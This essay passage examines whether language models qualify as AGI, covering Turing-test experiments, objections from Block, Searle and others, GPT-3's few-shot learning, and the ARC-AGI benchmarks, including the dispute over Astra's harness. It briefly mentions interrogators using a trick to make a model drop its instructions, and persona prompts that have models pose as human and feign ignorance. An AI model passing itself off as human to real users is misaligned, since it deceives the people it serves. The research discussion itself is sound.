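| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
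| GPT-4.5, basic | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, basic | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

Judges took GPT-4.5 with the persona for the human nearly three-quarters of the time, and significantly more often than chance in both groups. The case for LLaMa is weaker. Jones and Bergen count its 45% among students as a pass because it is not significantly below 50%, but that figure comes from only 108 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 55%.

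The 15-minute games address the complaint that five minutes is too short. Another 205 online workers played 396 of these games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation and no option to stop early. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Its lead over the human witnesses was smaller and barely statistically significant, but the interrogators still could not tell which witness was human.

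Interrogators can find a machine more convincing as a human than a real person. Jones and Bergen explain that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and AI systems behave, and a real person may fit that idea badly. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well as the machine if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old.

### What the interrogators asked and relied on

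Turing imagined questions about poetry, chess and arithmetic. In 61% of games the interrogators made small talk about jobs or daily life, and in 50% they probed opinions, emotions, humour and experiences. They asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Their most common reasons for a verdict were style, such as a typo or a turn of phrase (27%), and the flow of the conversation (23%), though many cited only a feeling.

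Interrogators were most accurate when they typed nonsense or tried a standard trick for making a model drop its instructions, though few did either. Questions about the weather or human experiences worked worst, perhaps because the training text contains many descriptions of experiences such as being in love. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human, so a model in 2026 has to fake ignorance to seem human.

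Bergen concludes in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the Turing test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". He says the models won because they made mistakes as a person would, which is far from the mathematical and logical intelligence he thinks Turing had in mind.

The persona prompt matters for the same reason. With the basic prompt, GPT-4.5 won only 36% of its games and did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions of some kind and that further training could build the persona in. This is a fair defence of the claim that the models passed, but a weaker defence of the pass as a sign of general intelligence. Jones and Bergen had already done part of the work by trying five prompts and seven models in a preliminary study and keeping the best. A person who has to pass for a local works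 out alone what would give them away, and the models mostly failed to do this even though they had the facts they needed.

### A contrary result and later tests

Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, got the opposite result at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. They followed Turing's instructions more closely, setting no time limit and running games between a man and a woman as the benchmark. In the benchmark games, 16 of 37 interrogators (43%) identified the players correctly. When GPT-4-Turbo took the man's part against a human player, 36 of 37 (97%) identified them correctly. The games against the computer lasted 14 minutes on average, compared with 24 minutes for the games between a man and a woman.

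Temtsin and colleagues blame the five-minute limit for the passes that others have reported. Their data give this little support, since the length of a game did not predict whether the interrogator was right. They also recommend a limit of 14 to 23 minutes when guessing is the benchmark, and Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games fall within that range. A better explanation for the difference is that the model Temtsin and colleagues used, GPT-4-Turbo, was older and had a worse prompt. They told it to write in formal language, while Jones and Bergen's persona used slang. Temtsin and colleagues also asked the model to pause before answering, which a language model cannot do. Jones and Bergen's software added a delay, but unless Temtsin and colleagues' software did too, the speed of the replies may have given the machine away.

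A machine has since passed the test in Finnish too, though on a small scale. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) predicted that the language and culture would make imitation harder, but in 36 games the judges gave 17 correct verdicts and 16 wrong ones, and could not decide in the other three. Speech is still harder for machines to imitate. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners correctly classified 84% of the spoken dialogues between a person and a machine.

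Even in text, "indistinguishable" means that ordinary people cannot tell the difference in a short chat. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested automated judges on 557 pairs of Jones and Bergen's transcripts. The human interrogators had been right about 55% of these pairs. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 78%, and GPTZero, a commercial detector that uses a language model's probability for each word, was right about 89%. The persona cut the human score to 40% and Claude Opus 4.6's to 59%, but made little difference to GPTZero's. Text from a model in character therefore still carries a statistical trace that readers miss. GPTZero detects language models rather than AI in general, and it scored only 59% on ELIZA, a rule-based program that Claude Opus 4.6 identified every time. The best judges were released after the models they judged and may have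 seen similar output in training, so they might do worse against newer models.

Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between an interrogator's accuracy and their knowledge of language models or use of chatbots, but they did not recruit experts or pay interrogators for correct answers. They list both as future work, along with games of an hour or more. Games of that length are closer to what some forecasting questions about AGI require.

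### Passing as human and predicting human text

A language model can imitate humans in two senses. It can pass for a person in conversation, and its training rewards it for predicting what people write. Predicting text well is not enough to make a model pass. GPT-4.5 predicted text equally well with both prompts but passed reliably with only one. Developers also use human feedback to train assistants to readily disclose that they are AI systems, so a commercial model would quickly fail the test unless instructed otherwise. The models that passed had all been trained this way, so their success supports the loose reading of "GPT-3-style" but does not directly test the strict one.

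Prediction is the more interesting sense of imitation for AGI because, as Gwern argued, it can reward a model for getting facts and reasoning right. Take the sentence "The train left at 9.40 and took 85 minutes, so it arrived at". A model that has learned only that a time comes next, and treats all 1,440 minutes of the day as equally likely, has a loss of about 10.5 bits. A model that does the addition and puts nearly all its probability on 11.05 has a loss close to zero. Memorising the answer would work for this sentence but not for the many others with different times, so over enough text the most efficient way to predict such sentences is to add. Prediction can even be harder than writing, because a chemist who reports a melting point has measured it, while the model has to estimate it from the rest of the page.

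The same penalty can favour wrong answers. Suppose that 70% of the texts that name the capital of Australia give Canberra and 30% give Sydney. A model that assigns the two cities those probabilities receives an average penalty of 0.88 bits, while one that assigns Canberra 99% and Sydney 1% receives about 2 bits, even though Canberra is correct. Training on prediction alone therefore moves the model towards the 70/30 split. A good predictor will also use clues in the text, and give Sydney a higher probability after a paragraph full of other mistakes. It may have the information needed for the correct answer and still produce the wrong one, because the prompt resembles the work of someone who would get it wrong.

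A language model's tendency to imitate human limitations helps it in the imitation game, where typos and gaps in knowledge convinced the interrogators, but is a handicap under almost every definition of AGI. Feedback tuning and reinforcement learning have reduced this tendency, making the model more useful but less like a person unless it is given a persona. A system could therefore easily get worse at the Turing test as it gets closer to AGI.

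### The ELIZA effect

*RogueAI* (2026) observes that language models routinely pass casual imitation games, yet few researchers take this as evidence of intelligence in any robust sense. Some writers do use it to argue that AGI already exists. Skeptics rely on several old objections, but most definitions of AGI require only ability, so a system could still qualify even if an objection about understanding or consciousness is correct.

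One objection to the Turing test is that people are poor judges. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA in 1966. Its most famous script imitates a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's statements into questions, and people attributed understanding and sympathy to it. This tendency to read a mind into a simple program is now called the ELIZA effect, and it has been a problem for the test for decades. The Loebner Prize, an annual Turing-test contest, began in 1991. According to Temtsin and colleagues, its organisers made the top award harder to win because some chatbots were doing well without showing any real capacity for thought.

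In Jones and Bergen's experiment, interrogators judged ELIZA to be the human 23% of the time, and GPT-4o did no better. Many of those who chose ELIZA thought it was too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. That is a poor way to identify a human, but it differs from the mistake of Weizenbaum's users, who credited ELIZA with a mind because of its conversation, so the 23% is weaker evidence of that mistake than it first appears.

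The best reply to the objection about the ELIZA effect is that the interrogator compares a person and a machine side by side. An interrogator who talks to one partner at a time can be generous to everybody, but in this design generosity helps both equally, and the interrogator still has to choose. ELIZA lost 77% of its games under this arrangement, and the persona versions of GPT-4.5 and LLaMa did significantly better than ELIZA in both groups. The ELIZA effect therefore can't explain GPT-4.5's result, though it remains a good reason to distrust impressions formed in ordinary use, where people have no human to compare the machine with. The effect concerns the evidence for ability, and other tests of ability can avoid it.

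### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that even a perfect judge could be wrong about whether a machine is intelligent. In his thought experiment, programmers write down every sensible conversation that could fit into a test of a given length. Each time the interrogator types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and sends the next line. The machine passes, but Block concluded that all the intelligence belongs to the programmers and that the machine has no more than a toaster does.

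Turing had considered a simpler device of this kind, a recording of someone reading a sonnet with a switch to turn it on. He proposed to keep questioning it. In his sample dialogue, the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the poem, then suggests "a winter's day", and later objects that Christmas is a winter's day. A recording could not answer these questions, but Block's table could, because by assumption it contains the whole exchange.

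No one could build the table, however. If the interrogator sends 11 messages of 50 characters in a 15-minute chat, that side of the conversation alone has about 2³⁸⁵ likely versions, or roughly 10¹¹⁶, at 0.7 bits per character, Gwern's figure for how well people predict English. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, so it cannot be looking up whole conversations. It has to generate its replies from something far more compact than a list, which it can do only by exploiting regularities in language and in the subjects people talk about.

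Block replied to the objection about size that his machine only has to be conceivable, because he was attacking the idea that intelligence consists in giving the right responses. He seems to be right. How a system produces its answers matters to whether it is intelligent, and *Interrogating artificial agency* likewise concludes that a judgement about whether an AI system is an agent has to draw on both its behaviour and its architecture. But a pass by a real machine can still be evidence of intelligence, since any machine that fits into the universe must work differently from Block's.

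The definitions of AGI also give different results for the imaginary table. The table has every conversational ability that the test can reveal, so it would have to receive credit within that range under a scheme like that of Morris and colleagues, which is based only on performance. It would receive none under Wang's definition, because it never adapts and needs more storage than exists.

### Searle's Chinese room

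In 1980, John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book in English. People pass in questions written in Chinese. The man follows rules for matching one set of shapes with another and passes out answers that a native speaker could have written, without understanding either the questions or the answers. A computer running a program also just manipulates symbols according to rules, so Searle concluded that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

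The usual reply is that the man is only one part of the system. He does the job of a processor, and no one expects a processor to understand Chinese. The whole system, including the rules and the stored information, might understand it. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand a word. Defenders of the reply say his head would then hold a second system, which understands Chinese although he does not. Neither side can prove its case from the story, because it doesn't settle what understanding requires. The story also leads us to picture a slim rule book, but rules that produced such answers would have to contain a great deal of information about the world.

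Thirty years earlier, Turing had answered a related objection from the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who said that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that, by this standard, nobody can be sure that other people think either, since the only way to check would be to be them. We rely instead on a "polite convention that everyone thinks", which he proposed extending to machines. He also thought that many claims about what machines will never do, such as have a sense of humour, were disguised forms of this objection. His reply shows that behaviour is a large part of our evidence about other minds, but not that it is the only evidence. Other people also have brains like ours and came about in the same way, neither of which is true of a language model.

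Deciding whether a system is AGI doesn't require settling this dispute. Searle's story assumes that the answers are as good as a native speaker's, so he grants the ability in full. None of the definitions, from Legg and Hutter's to that of Hendrycks and colleagues, requires understanding beyond performance or adaptation. His argument could still affect recognition, because someone who accepts it may refuse to call a system intelligent whatever it can do.

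### Stochastic parrots

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues made a similar criticism of language models in 2021. They described a language model as a "stochastic parrot", a system that strings together pieces of language according to how they combine in its training data, without reference to what they mean. Readers find the result coherent because they are used to treating text as someone's attempt to communicate.

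The phrase covers both a claim about meaning and an expectation about ability. The claim about meaning is that a network that has only ever received text has no contact with the things the text is about. This resembles Searle's claim, and Carlos Montemayor raised similar doubts about GPT-3 in 2020. Adding images and sound weakens the argument but doesn't refute it, since a critic can say that pixels are just another kind of pattern.

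The expectation about ability has held up less well. If models only recombined familiar phrases, they should fail wherever the right answer depends on the facts rather than on how people usually write. The train example shows why training on prediction pushes a model to do more than recombine phrases, and GPT-5's full marks in mathematics from Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that training has had this effect. *Interrogating artificial agency* notes the same mismatch between the dismissive label and the range of things ChatGPT can do, from editing code to sitting exams. "Stochastic" accurately describes how a model chooses its words, but "parrot" implies repetition, which is not how a model gets a new sum right.

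Bender and colleagues could reply that most exam questions closely resemble passages in the training text, so a model may earn high marks by using many learned patterns and very little reasoning. Researchers can't test this through conversation, because small talk is so common in that text. They need problems unlike any the model was trained on.

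## Learning from a prompt, from experience and from new problems

People who say that a language model learns can mean four things. Training sets the model's weights before anyone uses it. In-context learning lets the trained model pick up a task from its prompt. Continual learning would let it gain and keep knowledge and skills while in use. Efficient learning means mastering an unfamiliar task with little experience. Researchers test this with problems unlike any in the training text. By 2026 language models had become very good at unfamiliar puzzles, but they still kept little of what they learned in use.

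### GPT-3's few-shot results

In 2020, Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on dozens of tasks, including three-digit addition. Each addition prompt ended with a question such as "What is 248 plus 375?", and GPT-3 had to continue the text with the answer. The prompt contained no solved sums in the zero-shot condition, one in the one-shot condition and dozens in the few-shot condition. GPT-3's weights were the same in all three conditions, so any difference in accuracy came from the prompt.

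| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition | 34.2% | 65.5% | 80.4% |
| Five-digit addition | 0.7% | 3.5% | 9.3% |
| Removing stray symbols from between a word's letters | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Reading a word spelled backwards | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

GPT-3's accuracy at three-digit addition rose from 34% without examples to 80% with them, but Brown and colleagues left open whether it learned new tasks from its examples or recognised tasks it had met in training. They searched the training text for 2,000 of the additions and found only 17, and some of GPT-3's mistakes came from failing to carry a one, which suggests that it was calculating rather than just recalling memorised sums. But it probably didn't learn to add from the prompt. It already had much of the skill, since it got a third of the sums right without examples, and the examples may mainly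 have shown it what kind of answer to give. It nearly always failed with five-digit numbers.

The task with stray symbols is better evidence of learning. GPT-3 could hardly do it without examples, and Brown and colleagues thought it too artificial to be common in the training text, though they couldn't be certain. This learning had limits, since no number of examples helped GPT-3 with reversed words.

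In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave 12 models, including GPT-3, prompts in which the example answers were random, so that an enthusiastic film review might be labelled "negative". Accuracy barely fell. The models seemed to get the type of text and the available labels from the examples, and to rely on their training for the rest. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) consistently reversed the labels instead. Small models still called favourable reviews positive, but the largest ones tended to follow the examples and call them negative, which a model that only recalled a familiar task would not do.

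Models use what they already know when a task looks familiar. Large ones can also follow a simple new rule that contradicts that knowledge, such as reversing two labels, but that is a very small thing to learn.

### What a model keeps

What a model learns in context lasts only as long as the context. If someone teaches GPT-3 to remove stray symbols in one session, its accuracy starts again from 8% in the next. This is why GPT-5 gets zero for long-term memory storage in the AGI score.

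Developers have tried to fill the gap with weight updates and with two methods that leave the network unchanged, stored notes and retrieval. When the notes become too long to fit in a prompt, retrieval software searches them, or a larger collection of documents, and inserts only the passages that seem relevant.

Notes can also be wrong, and the model may keep relying on the mistake. In *Continual Harness*, Seth Karten describes an agent for unfamiliar video games that tries to limit this. Each note has a confidence rating from 1, for an untested guess, to 5, for something the agent has confirmed repeatedly. A separate component revises the agent's stored material at regular intervals and whenever the agent loses a game or completes a level.

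A harder problem is that much skill is difficult to write down. In *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a saxophone teacher who sends each pupil away after the first mistake and gives the next pupil written instructions on what went wrong, so that no pupil learns to play. Patel thinks companies get less use out of language models than they might because the models cannot build up experience of a job as an employee does. The analogy fits less well where notes are enough. Notes could easily record a client's preferred date format or why a piece of code failed last week, but probably not an editor's sense of whether a sentence sounds right.

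Updating the weights could in principle store such skills. The long-standing difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages what the network learned before, because the same weights serve many purposes. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote its own study material about a passage and trained on that material. It then answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly without seeing it, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as it studied more passages one after another, its performance on the earlier ones declined. A company would also have to store separate changes for every customer, and if a model kept changing, its developer's safety tests would have been run on an earlier version.

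Deployed systems therefore retain information mostly as text. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex keep the model's private reasoning as part of the conversation. When a conversation grows too long, the software replaces it with a summary and continues, which OpenAI calls compaction. Summaries and saved notes let a model work on a task for much longer than GPT-3 could and appear to know a returning user. However, its weights normally stay the same until the developer trains a new version.

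### Chollet's definition of intelligence

François Chollet, a French software engineer and AI researcher, proposed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. ARC Prize, the project he later co-founded to test AI systems, puts this more simply as how quickly a system can learn new skills. Chollet gave a formula, and its core is:

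intelligence = average over many tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience)

- Skill is how well the system has to perform on the task.
- Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what the system practised.
- Prior knowledge is what the system had to begin with that helps with the task, including anything its designers built in.
- Experience is the relevant information it takes in while learning.

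Suppose two systems each start with 100 units of prior knowledge and learn to play a new board game equally well. The first needs 100 units of experience and the second needs 9,900. Adding prior knowledge to experience gives denominators of 200 and 10,000, so the first system scores 50 times as high.

Chollet discounts skill that comes from large amounts of data because, with enough practice games or hand-written rules, even a system that learns very badly can become excellent at one fixed task. Its excellence then reflects the developer's effort. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes an example, a small model that solved about 76% of the public puzzles in a test Chollet designed, after about four hours of training and testing on a single chip. Its designers had built the puzzles' two-dimensional layout into the model and trained it only on the puzzles. It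 reached only 17% on the next version of the test, and nobody would call it a general intelligence.

Like Legg and Hutter, Chollet measures information by the length of the shortest program, so his formula is also impossible to compute. He designed the test as a practical substitute. It is meant to measure skill while holding prior knowledge and experience to roughly the same low level for everyone.

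### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In an invented puzzle based on a rule that Cognizant mentions, the first grid contains a red shape of three cells, a green one of five and a blue one of nine. Only the blue shape remains in the second grid, so the rule could be to keep the blue shape or to keep the largest. In the next pair, the largest shape is red and only that shape remains, so the rule is to keep the largest. The solver then applies the rule to a new grid. The answer counts only if every cell is right, though solvers normally get two attempts. The score is the percentage of puzzles solved.

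The puzzles use no words and draw on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and the difference between inside and outside. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds over a puzzle on average. The puzzles were much harder for language models. Chollet wrote in December 2024 that GPT-3 had scored 0% and that GPT-4o had reached only 5% four years later.

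Two methods changed this. The first, test-time training, briefly adjusts a system's weights on the examples in the puzzle before it answers, and it brought the best entry in the foundation's 2024 competition to 53.5%. The second, which OpenAI used for o1 and o3, trains models to reason at length before they answer. According to the ARC-AGI-3 paper, the latest models without such reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. This weakens the case for a model that is "GPT-3-style" in the strict sense, because text predictors much larger than GPT-3 had still not learned to do what most people can do in half a minute.

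ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with the same format but rules that take several steps to work out. People take about five minutes per puzzle. The winner of that year's competition scored 24%. In July 2026, Anthropic's new model scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

The foundation suspects that part of this progress came from extensive training on similar puzzles, as Chollet warned could happen. A developer can have a model invent millions of them, check its own solutions and train on the successful ones. The ARC-AGI-3 paper cites a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in which the prompt represented each colour by a number but didn't say which number meant which colour, or that the puzzle came from ARC-AGI. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as ARC-AGI does. This shows that the model had learned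 the format, but not that it had seen the answers, because it could have learned the format from the public puzzles, which have been on the web since 2019, and the official scores come from unpublished ones. Familiarity with the format is still a form of experience, so it makes a high score less impressive on Chollet's definition.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple video games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year's competition, lists the new abilities the games were meant to require: exploration, planning, memory, goal acquisition and alignment. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has a few keys, an undo button and sometimes the option to click on a cell. AI models are told that they are playing a game and should try to win, but not what the rules are or what winning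 involves. In one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, a player has to find out by trial and error which objects move, which are dangerous and where to go. Each game has several levels, and players have to combine what they learned in earlier levels to complete later ones. There are 135 games, 110 of them unpublished.

The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number a person needs:

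level score = (human actions / model actions)²

If a person needs 10 actions to finish a level and the model needs 20, the model gets 25% for that level. If it needs 50, it gets 4%. Testers normally stop a model at that point, when it has used five times as many actions as the person. A cap limits the credit for using fewer actions than the person. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first is worth 1/15 of the marks and the last is worth 5/15. The total score is the average over all games.

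This makes very low scores easy to misread. A model that completed only the first level of every game, taking five times as many actions as a person, would score about 0.3%. The best model at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, so it made almost no progress beyond the easy opening levels.

The ARC-AGI-3 paper states that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it on their first attempt, not that a typical person would score 100%. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's game records that the average tester scored 48% on the 25 public games. The scoring rules have also changed slightly. At the release, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the human baseline was the second-best of ten players and that Opus 4.6 had scored 0.25%. The April revision of the paper compares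 models with a player nearer the middle of those who finished each level, and reports a score of 0.50% for Opus 4.6.

### From 0.5% to 99.9% in six months

Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games stayed close to zero for a while. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey published in March 2026, concluded from an early version of the games that even systems that did well on the older puzzles could not learn on their own.

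Then OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and on 24 July 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra wrote itself compact notes in an algebra-like notation it invented for each game, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. In the higher-scoring set-up, on its highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even when they won. It now thinks a leading model usually plays about as efficiently as a person once it understands a game.

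These results, on games the public had not seen, overturn the survey's conclusion. They also weaken Bennett's prediction that large models would always struggle with novelty, although Astra may count as one of the hybrids he allowed for.

It is less certain how novel the games were to the models, because Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format had become public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and tied with two other models. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on games of the same type, though his test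 can't show what data Anthropic used. One private benchmark is limited evidence, and it doesn't cover Astra, but the same uncertainty applies to any model trained after March 2026.

### The dispute over the harness

Astra's two scores come from two versions of the harness, the software around the model, which keep different information between moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's model. It passes on the model's visible reply with each move, so the model can leave itself notes, but it discards the private reasoning behind the move. The Provider Adapter harness uses the context management that OpenAI built for its own products. It keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next and compacts the history when it gets too long.

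| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The dispute began before Astra. In July, OpenAI complained that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game afresh after every action. Sol had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not to the plans behind them, and it lost the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. With retained reasoning and compaction, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI argues that its models learn during training to rely on their earlier reasoning, so a test that removes this reasoning measures them under conditions in which nobody uses them.

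The foundation had good reasons to test models without harnesses. It had hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and then tried them on the others. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another it was 0% with or without the harness. A harness can evidently contain a good deal of its designers' understanding of a game. In the April paper, the foundation therefore excluded harnesses from the official scores, because it thought a future AGI shouldn't need outside help that people do without.

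Retained reasoning is a different kind of help, since it contains no information about the games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet drew this distinction in reply to OpenAI, ruling out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepting general settings that every customer can use. He conceded that using different settings for different companies makes comparisons less equal, but thought this acceptable if the testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize's testing policy now allows both kinds of result, with separate labels.

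TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues the opposite. With OpenAI's adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 96.7%, 34 points more than it scored with maximum effort in the Standard harness. TNW also points out that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the figures came from different harnesses.

That criticism of the comparison is right, but the headline goes too far. In the Standard harness Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, and no adapter accounts for that difference. Sol also had retained reasoning and compaction when it scored 38.3%, though that was on the public games. The adapter only lets a model use what it has already worked out. The "None" row may not show an absence of reasoning. Astra does better in the Standard harness with effort set to "None" than with low effort, possibly because a model without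 private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which that harness keeps.

The two scores are useful for different purposes. The 62.7% should be compared with Opus 5's 30.16%, because both models had a provider-neutral interface. The 99.9% is a better guide to how well the system as sold can learn a new game. Its test conditions were also closer to those of the human tests in one respect, since people could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. But ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should also be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, where Astra missed more than a third of the marks. If memory is one of the abilities being tested, it matters whether the model or the software manages it.

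On the loose reading of "GPT-3-style", the software is part of the system, so the higher score counts. But it is still a score for in-context learning, because Astra's weights didn't change while it played. Astra worked out each game within a single session, and would have to learn it again in a new session unless someone saved its notes.

ARC Prize said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this when Astra came close to one. The games are small, their rules involve no chance, and each has a definite way to win, unlike most problems outside a test. ARC Prize calls Astra meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that it is AGI. It is considering how a successor to the test could measure open-ended innovation.

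### How much data learning should take

ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a model takes in a game, but not the text it was trained on. One of the oldest complaints about GPT-3 concerns the amount of training text. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach has objected that such models need far more data than people do, which suggests that they learn differently and less efficiently.

GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, or roughly 220 billion words, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute about 1,700 years without a break. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on realistic amounts of text, set a limit of 100 million words because children hear at most about that many by the age of 13. GPT-3 therefore had at least 2,000 times as much language as a 13-year-old, who can hold a better conversation. Brown and colleagues listed this inefficiency in training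 among GPT-3's limitations.

A common reply is that children don't learn from words alone. The AI researcher Yann LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes. By that estimate, the child has had about a hundred times as much data as GPT-3, whose training text came to about 10¹² bytes. But most of what children see is repetitive, and children who are born blind learn to speak fluently from about as much language as sighted children hear. LeCun himself uses the figure to argue that text is too poor a source to produce human-level intelligence.

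Another reply is that evolution did most of a person's training, so it is fairer to compare a model's training with hundreds of millions of years of evolution plus a childhood. This must be partly right, since people are born ready to learn language and chimpanzees are not. However, the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes (3 billion letters at 2 bits each) and has to describe the whole body, while GPT-3's weights take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. People therefore can't inherit anything like the detailed knowledge that training stores in a model. They must mainly inherit a very good way of learning, which is what Bach says is missing.

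The most effective reply is that training happens only once. After it, GPT-3 could pick up some tasks from a few examples, and Astra needed fewer actions than people to master a new game. Only efficiency after training matters to someone who wants to know what a system can do from now on. Most definitions of AGI are consistent with this view. OpenAI's charter, Morris and colleagues' levels and Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score all leave out how much data a system needed. Bennett's definition includes it, and Chollet's does to the extent that the training was relevant to the task. It is hard to say how relevant billions of web pages are to an invented video game. Astra's result is strong evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense if they are hardly relevant, but much weaker evidence if Astra also practised on many similar games.

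The ARC-AGI-3 paper argues that reasoning models work well only in fields where their training covered enough of the subject and a computer can check the answers, whereas human reasoning isn't tied to particular fields in this way. Astra's success with the games counts against the strong form of this claim, though players can at least see when they have completed a level. The claim is more plausible for work where relevant text is scarce and success is hard to check, such as judging what a particular client will accept. A new employee learns this from a few dozen cases over some months. A model could have the same cases in its prompt, but it would need to draw the right lessons from them and remember those lessons the following month.

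## Whether language models have a sense of humour

In 1950 Turing listed things that people said no machine would ever do, including fall in love, learn from experience, enjoy strawberries and cream, do something really new, and have a sense of humour. He wrote that people usually gave no reason for these claims. They had seen thousands of machines, nearly all designed for one narrow purpose, and assumed that every future machine would be similar. He also expected that explaining how a machine did one of these things would not impress anybody, because people would think any mechanical method "rather base".

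Turing discussed several items on the list separately, but not humour. His reply rebuts a bad argument that machines can't be funny, but it doesn't show that they can. Language models now write jokes that, at least in some experiments, people rate as highly as human ones. How much evidence this provides of general intelligence depends on what the model contributed to the joke.

### What it takes to get a pun

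A sense of humour includes recognising a joke, explaining why it is funny, producing a new one, and judging what will amuse a particular audience. People tend to have all of these abilities to some degree, but a language model can be good at one and poor at another.

*Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2022) mentions three families of theories about what makes things funny. One traces humour to a feeling of superiority, and another to the release of some constraint. The third, incongruity theory, is the most useful here because it specifies what a listener has to work out. In this theory, a joke sets up one interpretation and then introduces something that doesn't fit it. The listener is amused when they find a second interpretation that explains the misfit.

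*Pun Unintended* (Zangari and Marcuzzo, 2025) includes the pun "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon". The sentence needs a verb at the end, and "dragon" is a noun. But it sounds like "drag on", as long stories do, and dragons belong in fairy tales, so the wrong word still makes sense. The pun needs both the sound and the two meanings. Replacing "dragon" with "wyvern", another mythical beast, loses the sound. "Prolong" keeps the idea of length but loses the dragon. "Brag gone" sounds roughly right but means nothing.

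### Recognising jokes that no longer work

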